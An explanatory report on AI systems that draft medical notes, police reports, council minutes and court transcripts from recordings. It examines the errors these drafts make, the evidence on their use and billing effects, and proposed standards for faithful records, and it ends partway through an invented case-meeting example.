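# AI-written official records: medical notes, police reports, meeting minutes and court transcripts

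## What an official record is and how an AI system writes one

An official record is the document an institution treats as its authoritative account of an interaction between people. Examples include a doctor's note of a consultation, a police report, the minutes of a council meeting and the transcript of a court hearing. People who were not present later rely on these documents to treat the patient, charge the suspect, carry out the council's decision or hear the appeal. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of them from memory, from notes or in shorthand. AI systems now draft many of them from a recording, and a person checks and signs the draft.

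Draft One, a program from the American company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. An officer tested it on a past case involving a person with a hidden firearm. The draft included a claim that this person had "previously made threats against" a woman's life, but by the officer's account, the woman had said on the footage that there were "no threats or anything like that". The criminologists Fradella and White (2026) retell the case in *AI is writing police reports*, citing an ABC News report of October 2026. Nobody acted on the draft because it was a test, but in a live case a prosecutor could have read that sentence when deciding what to charge. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, as Fradella and White point out, so the police report is often the main account used to resolve a case.

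### The four records

The source of a record is the interaction and whatever captured it, usually an audio or video recording. In the firearm case, the source was the conversation with the woman and the body-camera footage of it. The signatory is the person, such as a doctor, officer, clerk or court reporter, who approves the record and is responsible for all of it, including the sentences they did not write.

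A verbatim record, such as a court transcript, must include every word spoken. Medical notes, police reports and most meeting minutes are summary records, which select and reword what people said and did. A checker can compare a transcript with the audio and count the wrong words. This doesn't work for a summary, because a good summary leaves most of the words out. Before anyone can check a summary, the institution has to set a standard for what it must preserve.

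In medicine, the usual product is an AI scribe, which listens to a conversation and drafts a summary record of it. According to Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, the scribe works more like another clinician in the room, exercising judgement and selecting what to include, than like a stenographer.

| Record | Source | Verbatim or summary | Signatory | Main later readers |
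|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical note | Consultation, usually an audio recording | Summary | Doctor or other treating clinician | Other clinicians, insurers, the patient, courts in negligence cases |
| Police report | Encounter, usually body-camera audio | Summary | Officer | Prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges, insurers, misconduct investigators |
| Meeting minutes | Meeting, audio or video recording | Usually summary | Clerk or chair | Members, staff who carry out decisions, residents, auditors |
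| Court transcript | Hearing, audio recording or stenographer's notes | Verbatim | Court reporter or transcriber | Parties, their lawyers, appeal courts |

Social workers' case notes belong beside the minutes, although their readers are closer to those of a medical note.

Later readers often have little besides the official record to tell them what happened. A police report is generally the only written record of a significant encounter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The people a record describes may need it too. Those who have been in care use social workers' records to understand important events in their lives and to seek redress, according to the British Association of Social Workers' article *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

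### From recording to filed document

Most products follow the same steps. A device records the conversation. Software turns the sound into text and labels the speakers, and a language model writes a draft. A person then reviews the draft, signs it and files it.

What the recording captures limits what an AI system can accurately write. When the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local police forces, described report-writing tools in January 2025, the tools worked from audio alone and could not interpret video, so it helped if officers described events aloud as they happened. Similarly, if a patient points to her side and says "it hurts here", the doctor can see where the pain is, but an audio recording captures only her words. Microphones also pick up irrelevant sound. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) cites a draft police report in Utah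 in which an officer turned into a frog, after the microphone picked up a film playing in the background.

Speech recognition software then converts the sound to text by predicting which words fit it best. When the audio is unclear, the software can still produce ordinary words that nobody spoke. The British charity CARE gives an example from social work in which a child was talking about parents fighting and the transcript had "fishfingers or flies or trees". A reviewer can easily notice nonsense like this. But if the transcript has "fifteen milligrams" where the doctor said "fifty", a reviewer who does not remember the dose has no reason to question it.

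In speaker labelling, which engineers call diarization, the software separates the voices and assigns each stretch of speech to one of them. This is harder when people talk over each other or give one-word answers. The resulting error, misattribution, assigns words or acts to the wrong person. For example, a wife says "I stopped taking the tablets", and the transcript attributes the line to her husband, the patient.

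For a summary record, a language model then receives the labelled transcript, with instructions and often a template, and writes new text from it. A court transcript should skip this step, since any rewording is an error in a verbatim record. Two kinds of error occur mainly at this step. An omission leaves out something that the source established and the record's purpose required. For example, a patient who has come about a knee mentions chest pain on the stairs, and the note covers only the knee. An unsupported statement, which many people call a hallucination, is a claim in the record that the source does not support. CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an officer says "drop the gun" and the draft states that the suspect was armed. The suspect may have been armed, but the recorded words establish only that the officer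 gave the order.

Social workers have found unsupported statements in AI-written records. One told researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of AI, that a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" in a client. According to the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the client had at no point talked about suicide. Such a statement is serious in a care record because the next worker to open the file would have good reason to act on it.

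Speech recognition and the language model can each introduce errors, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warned that these errors can compound. The language model usually works from the transcript rather than the audio, so it can turn a garbled passage into a clear, confident sentence. The false threat in the firearm case could have arisen at either step. The recognition software may have dropped the word "no", or the language model may have added a threat because threats and hidden guns so often appear together in its training text. The sentence in the draft would look the same either way, so a reviewer could identify the cause only by checking the transcript and the audio.

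The first draft is the text the AI system produces before any person changes it, and human review starts from that text. With Draft One and a similar product, Truleo, the officer also fills in bracketed blanks that the software has left for further details, according to the COPS Office. The amount of checking varies widely. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute found that some social workers spent a few minutes on it and others spent hours. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) calls it unclear how much oversight the drafts need. The risk at this step is that the reviewer misses a plausible error, for example when a busy doctor approves "no known allergies" for a patient whom nobody asked about allergies.

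A signature makes the draft the institution's account and establishes who is responsible for it, without adding any facts. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, officers must sign off on a report's accuracy before submitting it. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the officer compared the text with the source. Similarly, a clerk can certify a transcript of a hearing without having listened to any of the hearing.

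Filing puts the signed record into the patient's chart, the case file or the court's system. The simplest mistake is to file it under the wrong person. Filing also lets earlier mistakes spread, because the next clinician or caseworker copies from the file into a new document. The UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building Local Transcribe, a tool for council staff designed so that an officer reviews any AI-written text before it reaches a case record. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (MHCLG, 2026) quotes the councils' wish: "Nothing AI‑generated should go onto a case without being checked."

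### How widely institutions use it

The best figures on how many people use these systems come from medicine. Doximity, an online network for American physicians, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes, up from 20% in April 2025. The American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports on an overlapping task in its 2026 survey: 30% of physicians use AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The survey's headline figure of 81% should not be used as a measure of scribe use, because it counts physicians who use AI of any kind in their practices, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. In Britain, 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through the Accurx platform, according to CARE,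 but that figure doesn't show how many use it.

Fradella and White report that hundreds of American police departments use Draft One. That is a small minority of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. San Francisco's police were piloting the program for citations and lower-level cases in January, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). In September, KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) described the number of Michigan departments using AI for reports as "small but growing".

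The figures for councils are less precise. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 84% of British councils using or exploring AI did so in corporate functions, a category that includes meeting minutes but also procurement, finance and cyber security. The share for minutes alone could be much smaller. Wigan Council approved the purchase of a meeting minutes assistant in January, according to Open Council Network's *Deployment of Meeting Minutes Assistant* (2026). Officials in Saratoga, California, use a tool called Hamlet to summarise council meetings from the agenda, supporting documents and recordings, according to Government Technology.

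Social work has adopted AI transcription faster than council administration generally. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) cites a 2025 poll suggesting that around a third of British social workers used generative AI tools that can transcribe. One product was in use in 85 local authorities that year. Twenty-two councils piloted Minute, the government-built forerunner of Local Transcribe. The ministry wants about 1,000 people in at least 12 councils to be using Local Transcribe by the end of the financial year.

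Nobody appears to have published a count of courts that rely on AI transcripts. Pohle (2026) reported in *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* that more American courtrooms are turning to real-time speech-to-text, often when no stenographer is available. In a 2025 survey of state courts, 17% of respondents said their court used generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). That figure covers generative AI for any purpose, so it is a poor guide to how many courts use AI for transcription.

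### Why institutions want it

Saving time is the most common reason given for using AI to write records. American doctors call the evening hours they spend catching up on work "pajama time", KFF Health News reports. According to Parker, social workers spend only around 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support. Police departments that struggle to fill basic posts hope to reduce the time officers spend typing, and Axon claims in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) that Draft One halves the time a report takes.

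That claim is disputed. Fradella and White cite a 2024 study of 85 officers and 755 reports, in which officers spent nearly an hour writing each report, and the research they review found that AI drafting did not save time. According to Local Government Lawyer, the British government claimed that early tests in central government saved officials an hour of administration for each one-hour meeting. These findings concern different documents and products, so neither refutes the other. A police report may send someone to prison, so it may need closer checking than a note of an internal meeting. An institution that counts the drafting time saved should subtract the time that proper checking takes, which could be substantial, since some social workers spend hours on review.

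Tight budgets and backlogs encourage organisations to use AI to write records. Financial pressure, staff shortages and paperwork drove adoption in the 17 local authorities that the Ada Lovelace Institute studied, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. In American state courts, half of the professionals surveyed in 2026 reported rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs, and clerks were in especially short supply, according to NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*.

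The shortage is most severe among court reporters. California's courts employed 1,101 of them in 2026. Between April 2023 and March 2026, the state's courts held about 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings, and 71.3% of them had no verbatim record, according to California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*. Without such a record, a parent who loses custody has a much harder time appealing. A court without a reporter often has to choose between an AI transcript and no transcript, so it may reasonably accept a tool that it would reject if a reporter were available.

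## Finding out which decisions will rest on the record

Whether an imperfect record is good enough depends on what people will use it to decide. A lawyer can still use a transcript with a few wrong words to recall what a witness talked about, but not to support an appeal that depends on whether the judge told the jury it "could" or "couldn't" consider a piece of evidence. Before choosing an AI system, an institution should list who will receive the record, what each recipient will use it to decide and whether they will be able to check the source.

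### Why a record gains authority over time

On the day of a consultation, the doctor and the patient both remember it, and either can dispute a wrong sentence in the note. A year later, the doctor has seen many other patients and may remember the visit only through the note. Asking the doctor whether the note is right is then a weak check, because the doctor will probably reread it to answer. An officer's testimony is a weak check on a police report for the same reason if the officer rereads the report before testifying.

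Most people who later read a record did not witness the events it describes. A prosecutor can read a police report in five minutes, but an hour of footage takes an hour to watch, so a busy prosecutor tends to watch it only when something in the report looks wrong, and a fluent false sentence doesn't look wrong. Some AI medical scribes do not store recordings or transcripts, according to GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the office that audits federal programmes for the US Congress. If a patient disputes a note from one of these products, nobody can settle the dispute by listening to a recording.

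Copying adds to a record's authority. AI scribes can also write referral and discharge letters and fill in parts of the patient's electronic record, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England. If a scribe gets a dose wrong, the referral letter and the medication list may both repeat it, and the specialist may quote it in a reply. The next doctor may take the agreement between these documents as confirmation, although they all come from one draft. Patients may have a right to request a correction to the original note, but correcting it does not correct the copies.

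### What a police report decides

A police report shapes charges and guilty pleas, and it can also influence whether a judge holds the suspect before trial and the sentence after a conviction. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, says it can also affect probation revocations, in which a court decides whether someone has broken the conditions of their release and should go to jail.

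Ferguson's 2025 argument about "generative suspicion" is based on the legal standards that American police and prosecutors must meet: reasonable suspicion for a stop, probable cause for an arrest and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. Officers' written accounts have long supplied many of the facts that courts test against these standards. If a language model drafts the account, some of those facts may come from its predictions of what a police report usually contains. Ferguson is most concerned about misdemeanours and minor felonies, where the authorities do little further investigation that might expose a mistake.

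He also argues that writing the account is a safeguard, according to *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Fan, 2025), a review of his article. Officers who write their own reports have to decide what they saw and choose words for it, and a defence lawyer can question them about those words. An officer who edited a draft may have chosen few of the words, and the lawyer may not know which ones to ask about. One department that used Draft One found it hard to tell AI-drafted reports from the rest, because officers mixed AI text with their own.

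Officers' own reports also contain errors and self-serving accounts, and a draft made from a recording could be closer to what people said. Ferguson's argument is theoretical and isn't evidence of how often AI-written text has changed a criminal charge or sentence. Still, it casts doubt on the common practice of introducing these tools in minor cases first, as San Francisco's police did with citations and lower-level cases. Less is at stake in each of those cases, but if Ferguson is right, errors in them are also the least likely to come to light.

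### An illustration: one wrong verb

In an invented case, two officers approach a man outside a shop. He sees them and walks away. They stop him, search him and find drugs. On the recording, one officer says that the man "headed off when he saw us". In the first draft of the report, the AI system changes this to "fled upon seeing officers". The officer remembers the man leaving and signs the report.

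The first decision is whether to charge him. A court may exclude the drugs if the stop was unlawful, so the prosecutor checks the officers' reason for it. Running from the police can help justify a stop much more than walking away can. The prosecutor reads "fled" and files the charge.

Next, a judge decides whether to release the man before trial, based partly on whether he is likely to come back to court. A man who fled from officers looks like a risk, so the judge sets bail that he cannot pay.

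The third decision is the defendant's plea. His lawyer would normally challenge the stop, but the report makes a challenge look weak, and the defendant would have to wait in jail for the hearing. He pleads guilty without anyone having watched the footage, which shows him walking.

### What transcripts and minutes decide

An appeal court usually decides whether the trial judge made a mistake by reading the transcript, without hearing the witnesses again. If the transcript leaves out a lawyer's objection, the appeal judges may conclude that the lawyer never objected and refuse to consider the point. That omission could do more damage than dozens of wrong words elsewhere.

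Minutes can become evidence when someone challenges a decision in court. Suppose a council approves a building project and a resident argues that councillors ignored the risk of flooding. The judge will want to know whether they discussed it, whether any member with a financial interest left the room and what the council voted for. An AI summary might reduce forty minutes of debate to "members discussed traffic and approved the application". Even if that is accurate, the council would struggle to show that it had considered flooding. Staff also act on minutes. If members approved spending "up to £50,000" and the minutes give "£50,000", staff may spend all of it.

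### What a medical note decides

The next clinician uses the note to choose a treatment. An insurer may use it to decide whether to pay for one, for example by checking whether the patient tried physiotherapy before asking for surgery. A disability assessor looks for evidence of what the claimant can do. If a surgeon says a patient is "doing well", meaning that her wound is healing, the assessor might think she can work.

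AI may write these later documents too. One physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* wanted AI to fill out disability forms and handle prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves treatment in advance. The physician also wanted to "fight the insurance companies' AIs with our AI".

In the United States, the note also affects how much is paid for care. A medical coder reads it and assigns standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that under fee-for-service payment, a visit coded as more complex earns the clinic more, and that in Medicare Advantage, the government pays private health plans for each member and pays more for those with more recorded illness.

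Upcoding means billing for more illness or more complex care than the facts justify. A longer list of diagnoses doesn't prove upcoding. As Dai and colleagues point out, busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions, so a fuller note can both raise the bill and be more accurate.

### Whether AI scribes raise the bill

The best-designed study of AI scribes and coding is a randomised trial in clinics in two American states. Its 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to start using a scribe in one of three waves over 24 weeks. They wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The trial was mainly about clinicians' well-being, but professional coders also scored how well a sample of 6,110 notes, half of them AI-generated, matched the diagnoses finally billed. *A Pragmatic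 Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reported that AI-generated notes averaged 6.87 out of 10 and human-written notes 5.94.

Those scores measure agreement between two documents. If a scribe invented a diagnosis and the clinic billed for it, the note and the bill would still match. The scores also don't indicate whether the billed diagnoses became more severe.

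In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) examined the payments directly, using 1.2 million visits at the University of California San Francisco's health system. They compared physicians who adopted a scribe with those who did not, before and after adoption. They counted relative value units, the standard American measure of the services a physician bills. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which accounts for part of the weekly rise. Insurers did not refuse adopters' claims more often. However, the physicians chose whether to adopt, and the researchers could not distinguish more accurate coding from upcoding.

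Weaker comparisons show larger increases. Trilliant Health, a data company, examined six large health systems that adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, according to the conference organiser HLTH (2026). But the systems adopted scribes only partway through those years, and coding levels were rising across outpatient care anyway, as Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* acknowledges. So the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scribes.

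Insurers blame AI for much higher costs, but their figures cover hospital billing tools as well as scribes. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* attributes about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding. In September, Emerson (2026) reported in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* the insurers' estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million in costs through 2025.

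The insurers' most specific evidence concerns anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients. At the hospitals where coded complexity grew fastest, the share of these patients diagnosed with it rose from roughly 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study*. Transfusions did not rise significantly at the hospitals with the biggest increases, Digital Health Insights reports. This suggests that diagnosis recording changed more than patients' health, although mild anaemia does not require a transfusion. The evidence for a link to AI is that the diagnoses rose as hospitals were adopting the tools.

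The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation "unsubstantiated" and points to older, sicker patients. An ageing population may explain some of the overall rise in costs, but it is a poor explanation for a threefold rise in one diagnosis among new mothers. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, offers a better defence. He argues that many AI tools find conditions that were already in the record but that hospitals had coded inconsistently.

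Billing per visit probably rises slightly where doctors use AI scribes, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the rise is justified by patients' conditions. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate the effect of more intensive coding from the effect of seeing more patients. Claims alone can't show whether a diagnosis was true, however. Checking that requires comparing notes with recordings, which Dai and colleagues recommend health systems do in random audits. Health systems can run these audits only if their scribes keep recordings.

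In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically paying many high-level visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. *Administrative AI*, from PHTI, a research institute that evaluates health technology, describes wider cuts of this kind, whose effects are not yet known. If a scribe leaves out the three treatments that a doctor considered, a difficult visit will look like a simple one, and the doctor can lose money.

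### When software reads the record

Tools that read patient records and suggest billing codes are already widely used, according to GAO, and newer ones may assign codes without a human coder. An AI scribe's unsupported statement that a patient has diabetes could then become a billed diagnosis without anyone checking it.

Layout can matter as well as content. While preparing the two-state trial, the researchers audited diagnosis coding with a language model they had checked against professional coders. A change to the note template cut documentation accuracy from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). Accuracy recovered after they redesigned the template and trained the users. An institution should therefore retest any software that reads its records whenever it changes their format.

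Software can also make legal judgements from a record. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained language models to judge whether police stops in a large American city were lawful. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer must be able to state specific facts that make it reasonable to suspect a crime. Attorneys read officers' short written accounts of 41,332 stops and decided whether each met this standard. Abrams and Choi trained existing models further on most of these decisions and kept some for testing.

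The best model, a version of GPT-4.1, agreed with the attorneys on 90.1% of the test cases. The attorneys had found 80.3% of all the stops lawful, so a checker who approved every stop would have scored about 80%. A law student trained for the task scored 77%. In a separate comparison of 1,311 stops, the attorneys agreed with the city's own lawyer 87% of the time. Abrams and Choi then applied the model to 1,010,099 stops, far more than lawyers could practically read.

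The attorneys and the model judged the stops from the officers' accounts, not from footage. The 90.1% therefore measures how well the model predicts a lawyer's opinion of the officer's account, and a model that scored 100% would still repeat every factual mistake in that account. In the invented case above, the attorney and the model would both read that the man "fled". If they both approved the stop, the test would count the model's answer as correct.

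Abrams and Choi recognise that officers might exaggerate, but they think this is unlikely to be common, because officers rarely faced consequences for unlawful stops and so had little reason to lie, and because the department checked accounts against body-camera footage. These points are more reassuring about deliberate lies than about drafting errors the officer never noticed. Abrams and Choi also argue that an officer's failure to explain a stop is itself a legal problem, whatever the footage shows. That argument assumes the officer wrote the explanation, but an AI system could write a convincing reason for an officer who could not have given one.

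They suggest that tools like Draft One could supply text for a model like theirs. Their model was trained on accounts written between 2012 and 2023, many as terse as "Male dispersed by police". It might be less accurate on polished AI prose, so a department should test it on AI-drafted reports before relying on it.

If drafting software often turned "headed off" into "fled", a new model trained on those reports could learn that people who leave when they see the police usually run. Developers could leave AI-drafted reports out of the training data, but only if the department had recorded which ones they were.

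## Setting the standard: what a faithful record must preserve

Once an institution knows which decisions will rest on a record, it has to tell its checkers what counts as an error. "The record must be accurate" is too vague. One checker would pass a note that leaves out a drug allergy, because every sentence in it is true, and another would reject it. A more usable definition has five tests:

1. Support: every statement rests on the source or on a named observation by the signatory.
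2. Completeness: the record contains what its purpose requires.
3. Attribution: words and acts belong to the right person.
4. Certainty: "I think" does not become "is", and a plan does not become a completed act.
5. Fair wording: the wording does not alter how a fair reader would judge the events.

The support test checks only whether anyone said, did or saw what the record states. Who said it and how sure they were are judged separately, under attribution and certainty. Without this division, nearly every error would count as an unsupported statement, and the institution could not tell a supplier what to fix.

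### How a record can fail one test and pass the rest

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, put 142 simulated consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Only the support test catches this error, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note gave the doctor's advice but left out the diagnosis behind it, gastroenteritis, so it would be incomplete even if everything in it were true.

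One AI scribe attributed a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother, which could change an estimate of the patient's own risk. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it. The test and patient were correct, but the next doctor might assume that someone had seen a normal result.

Fox and colleagues did not look for slanted wording. In a hypothetical example, an officer asks a driver about alcohol, and he says, "I had two beers." The report states that he "admitted drinking two beers". The content, speaker and certainty are right and nothing is missing, but "admitted" suggests that he had done something wrong.

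Checkers should compare each statement with the whole source, not just look for matching words. One doctor proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded that the spica had been applied. A checker who only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and approve the note.

Buyers should also ask which tests a supplier's "faithfulness" score covers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, reproduces the instructions for an LLM judge (a language model that checks another model's text) that was in commercial use. The judge was instructed not to flag information missing from the note, so a note that left out every allergy could still get a perfect score.

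### Measuring certainty

Checkers can compare certainty more consistently with a scale. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts clinical statements into five levels: definitely absent, probably present, possibly present, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. "Rule out pneumonia" belongs to the last level because it means the doctor wants to check for pneumonia. If a summary shortens this to "pneumonia", the next doctor may start treatment without ordering a test.

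Du and colleagues had three language models from 2025 summarise or rewrite 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements that expressed uncertainty. Without instructions to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and made about two in five statements definite. Adding those instructions did not fully prevent this. Newer models may do better, and the study used written documents, not conversations.

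Doubt may be easier to lose when it is spoken. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, and any rise in formal hedges was too small to make up for the loss. Patients and witnesses mostly hedge conversationally, so a summary could make them sound surer than they were.

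Automatic similarity scores are a poor check on whether a record preserves its source's level of certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), rewritten texts still scored as close in meaning to their sources after their certainty had shifted, and the shift persisted even when the length barely changed. Asking about certainty directly is better. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists suitable questions, such as whether a summary overstates a conclusion by dropping "may" or "suggests".

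### Observations that nobody said aloud

The support test accepts the signatory's own observations because a transcript omits much of what some records are meant to report. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 45 rehabilitation sessions in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*. They split the therapists' own notes into 862 claims and had five language models judge whether the session transcript supported each one.

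By majority vote of the five models, the transcript did not support 475 of the claims, or 55%. The therapists had based these on watching and handling the patient, on measurements, on the chart or on their own judgement. A therapist sees how steadily a patient walks and how much help they need to stand up, but has little reason to describe this aloud. The models may have misjudged some claims, but the transcript also did not support 225 (59%) of the 381 claims on which all five agreed.

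Limiting the record to what the transcript supports would therefore remove more than half of what these therapists chose to write. The share would be smaller in an ordinary consultation, where the doctor and patient say more of what matters aloud.

Better software can't recover this material from sound alone. Hossain and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a structured list of the medical concepts mentioned in the transcript, and told a model to add any that its draft lacked. With one model, this raised the share of spoken claims that reached the note from 50% to 60%, but the share of unspoken claims rose only from 9% to 11%. According to an LLM judge, about a quarter of the claims added across three models had no support in the transcript. The judge may have been wrong about some of them, but the result is a reason to recheck a note against the transcript after asking a model to make it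 more complete.

The observation must be named because AI systems also invent observations. Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note described the rash under "physical examination". If the standard allowed "clinical observations" in general, a checker could not tell that entry from a real finding.

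If a first draft made from audio includes an observation that no one said aloud, that observation is therefore unsupported, even if it is true. The draft should leave a blank for the finding, and the person who signs the record should fill it in.

### How much a draft may infer

The standard clinical format, the SOAP note, has four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the clinician's assessment, and the plan. The assessment requires inference, and researchers disagree about whether an AI system may make that inference.

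Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that a faithful medical note may include reasonable clinical inferences. They work at Augnito Research, the research group of a company that sells clinical documentation software. They had an LLM judge check notes that a language model had written from 100 consultations. When they let the judge accept reasonable clinical inference instead of requiring explicit support, the hallucination rate it reported fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

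Part of their case is plainly right. The strict judge rejected "postprandial pain" when the patient had described pain after eating, and "lisinopril" when the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Doctors could hardly write notes without translating patients' words in this way.

Diagnosis is harder. In the paper's printed example, a patient with burning stomach pain has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor orders tests and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a disease. The note records "Peptic ulcer disease" with no sign of doubt, and the lenient judge accepts the diagnosis. An ulcer is a reasonable suspicion, but the note presents it as the doctor's conclusion.

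Critics object that such an allowance lets invented details through, and this example supports them. The judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" partly because the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The doctor had not mentioned a specialist referral, but the judge accepted a plan to consider one because guidelines recommend it. The note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking), but he had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. At five cigarettes a day, that would be under four pack-years.

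The close match with the human annotators is weak evidence for the lenient rule, because two checkers can flag the same share of statements but disagree about which ones. The lenient rule also benefits a company that sells these products, because they appear to make fewer errors under it.

Faisal (2026), of the University of California, Davis, writes in *When Reasoning Hurts* that notes must be "strictly grounded in dialogue evidence" and that plausible additions put patients at risk. The paper assumes this standard and does not test it. If applied to signed notes, the standard would exclude the 475 unspoken claims in the Pittsburgh study.

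The dispute is easier to settle if the first draft and the signed record have different rules. The doctor who signs the record may infer a diagnosis, since that is part of a doctor's job. The AI system may translate what was said, but it should leave the diagnosis blank if nobody stated one. It should never infer a dose, a measurement, an examination finding or a completed test, because readers will assume someone checked it.

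Regulators make a similar distinction. Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the TGA, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and summarises, but a scribe that suggests diagnoses the clinician did not state probably is one. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, takes much the same position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A hospital that accepts inferred diagnoses from an ordinary scribe may be relying on a function that no regulator has reviewed. This already seems to happen in Australia. According to RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, users told the TGA that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" of their own.

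Checkers will still meet statements that are neither clearly supported nor invented. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a separate label to statements that can be supported only by adding outside knowledge to the source. One summary said that a golfer had won the Masters, but its source said only that he had worn the green jacket given to winners. About 9% of the sentences in the AI summaries they studied were of this kind. A hospital could use the same label to send such statements to the signatory, who knows whether the doctor made that inference.

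### What counts as complete

Only a court transcript has to be literally complete, recording every word. What counts as complete for medical notes, police reports and meeting minutes depends on the record's purpose, and so do the rules on observation and inference.

| Record | What it must contain | Unspoken observations | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court transcript | Every word and its speaker | Only those the court's rules call for, such as a nod | None |
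| Medical note | What the next clinician needs to treat the patient safely | The clinician's findings | The clinician's assessment, with its degree of doubt |
| Police report | Each person's account, and facts for and against suspicion | What the officer saw | The officer's reasons, kept apart from the facts |
| Minutes | Decisions, actions, declared interests and the main reasons | Attendance and votes | None |

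Britain's Royal College of Physicians objected to the MHRA's guidance, arguing that AI scribes "identify, interpret and prioritise" information. An institution can leave fewer such choices to the software by listing the items each type of record must include.

The list should also include where the most important items belong. Fox and colleagues reviewed 40 possible omissions that their checking system had dismissed, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But a doctor who reads only the allergy list will miss a penicillin allergy mentioned under family history.

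### One exchange, four records

In this invented exchange, Ms Reid, a council social worker, chairs a case meeting at the home of Mrs Hale, who has hurt her wrist. Mrs Hale's son Daniel, Dr Amin and PC Cole also attend, and a device records the audio.

1. Dr Amin asks, "How did you hurt your wrist, Mrs Hale?"
2. Mrs Hale answers, "I think Daniel grabbed it. It was, er, dark."
3. Daniel says, "I, um, I caught her. She was falling on the stairs."
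4. Dr Amin presses the wrist, Mrs Hale winces, and Dr Amin says, "It could be broken. I'd like an X-ray today."
5. PC Cole asks, "Mrs Hale, do you want to make a complaint?"
6. Mrs Hale says, "No. I want the stair rail mended."
7. Ms Reid says, "The council will mend it by Friday."

Dr Amin can see that it is the left wrist and that it is swollen. PC Cole noticed on the way in that the rail had come off the wall, but neither of them says so aloud.

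A court later orders a transcript of the recording:

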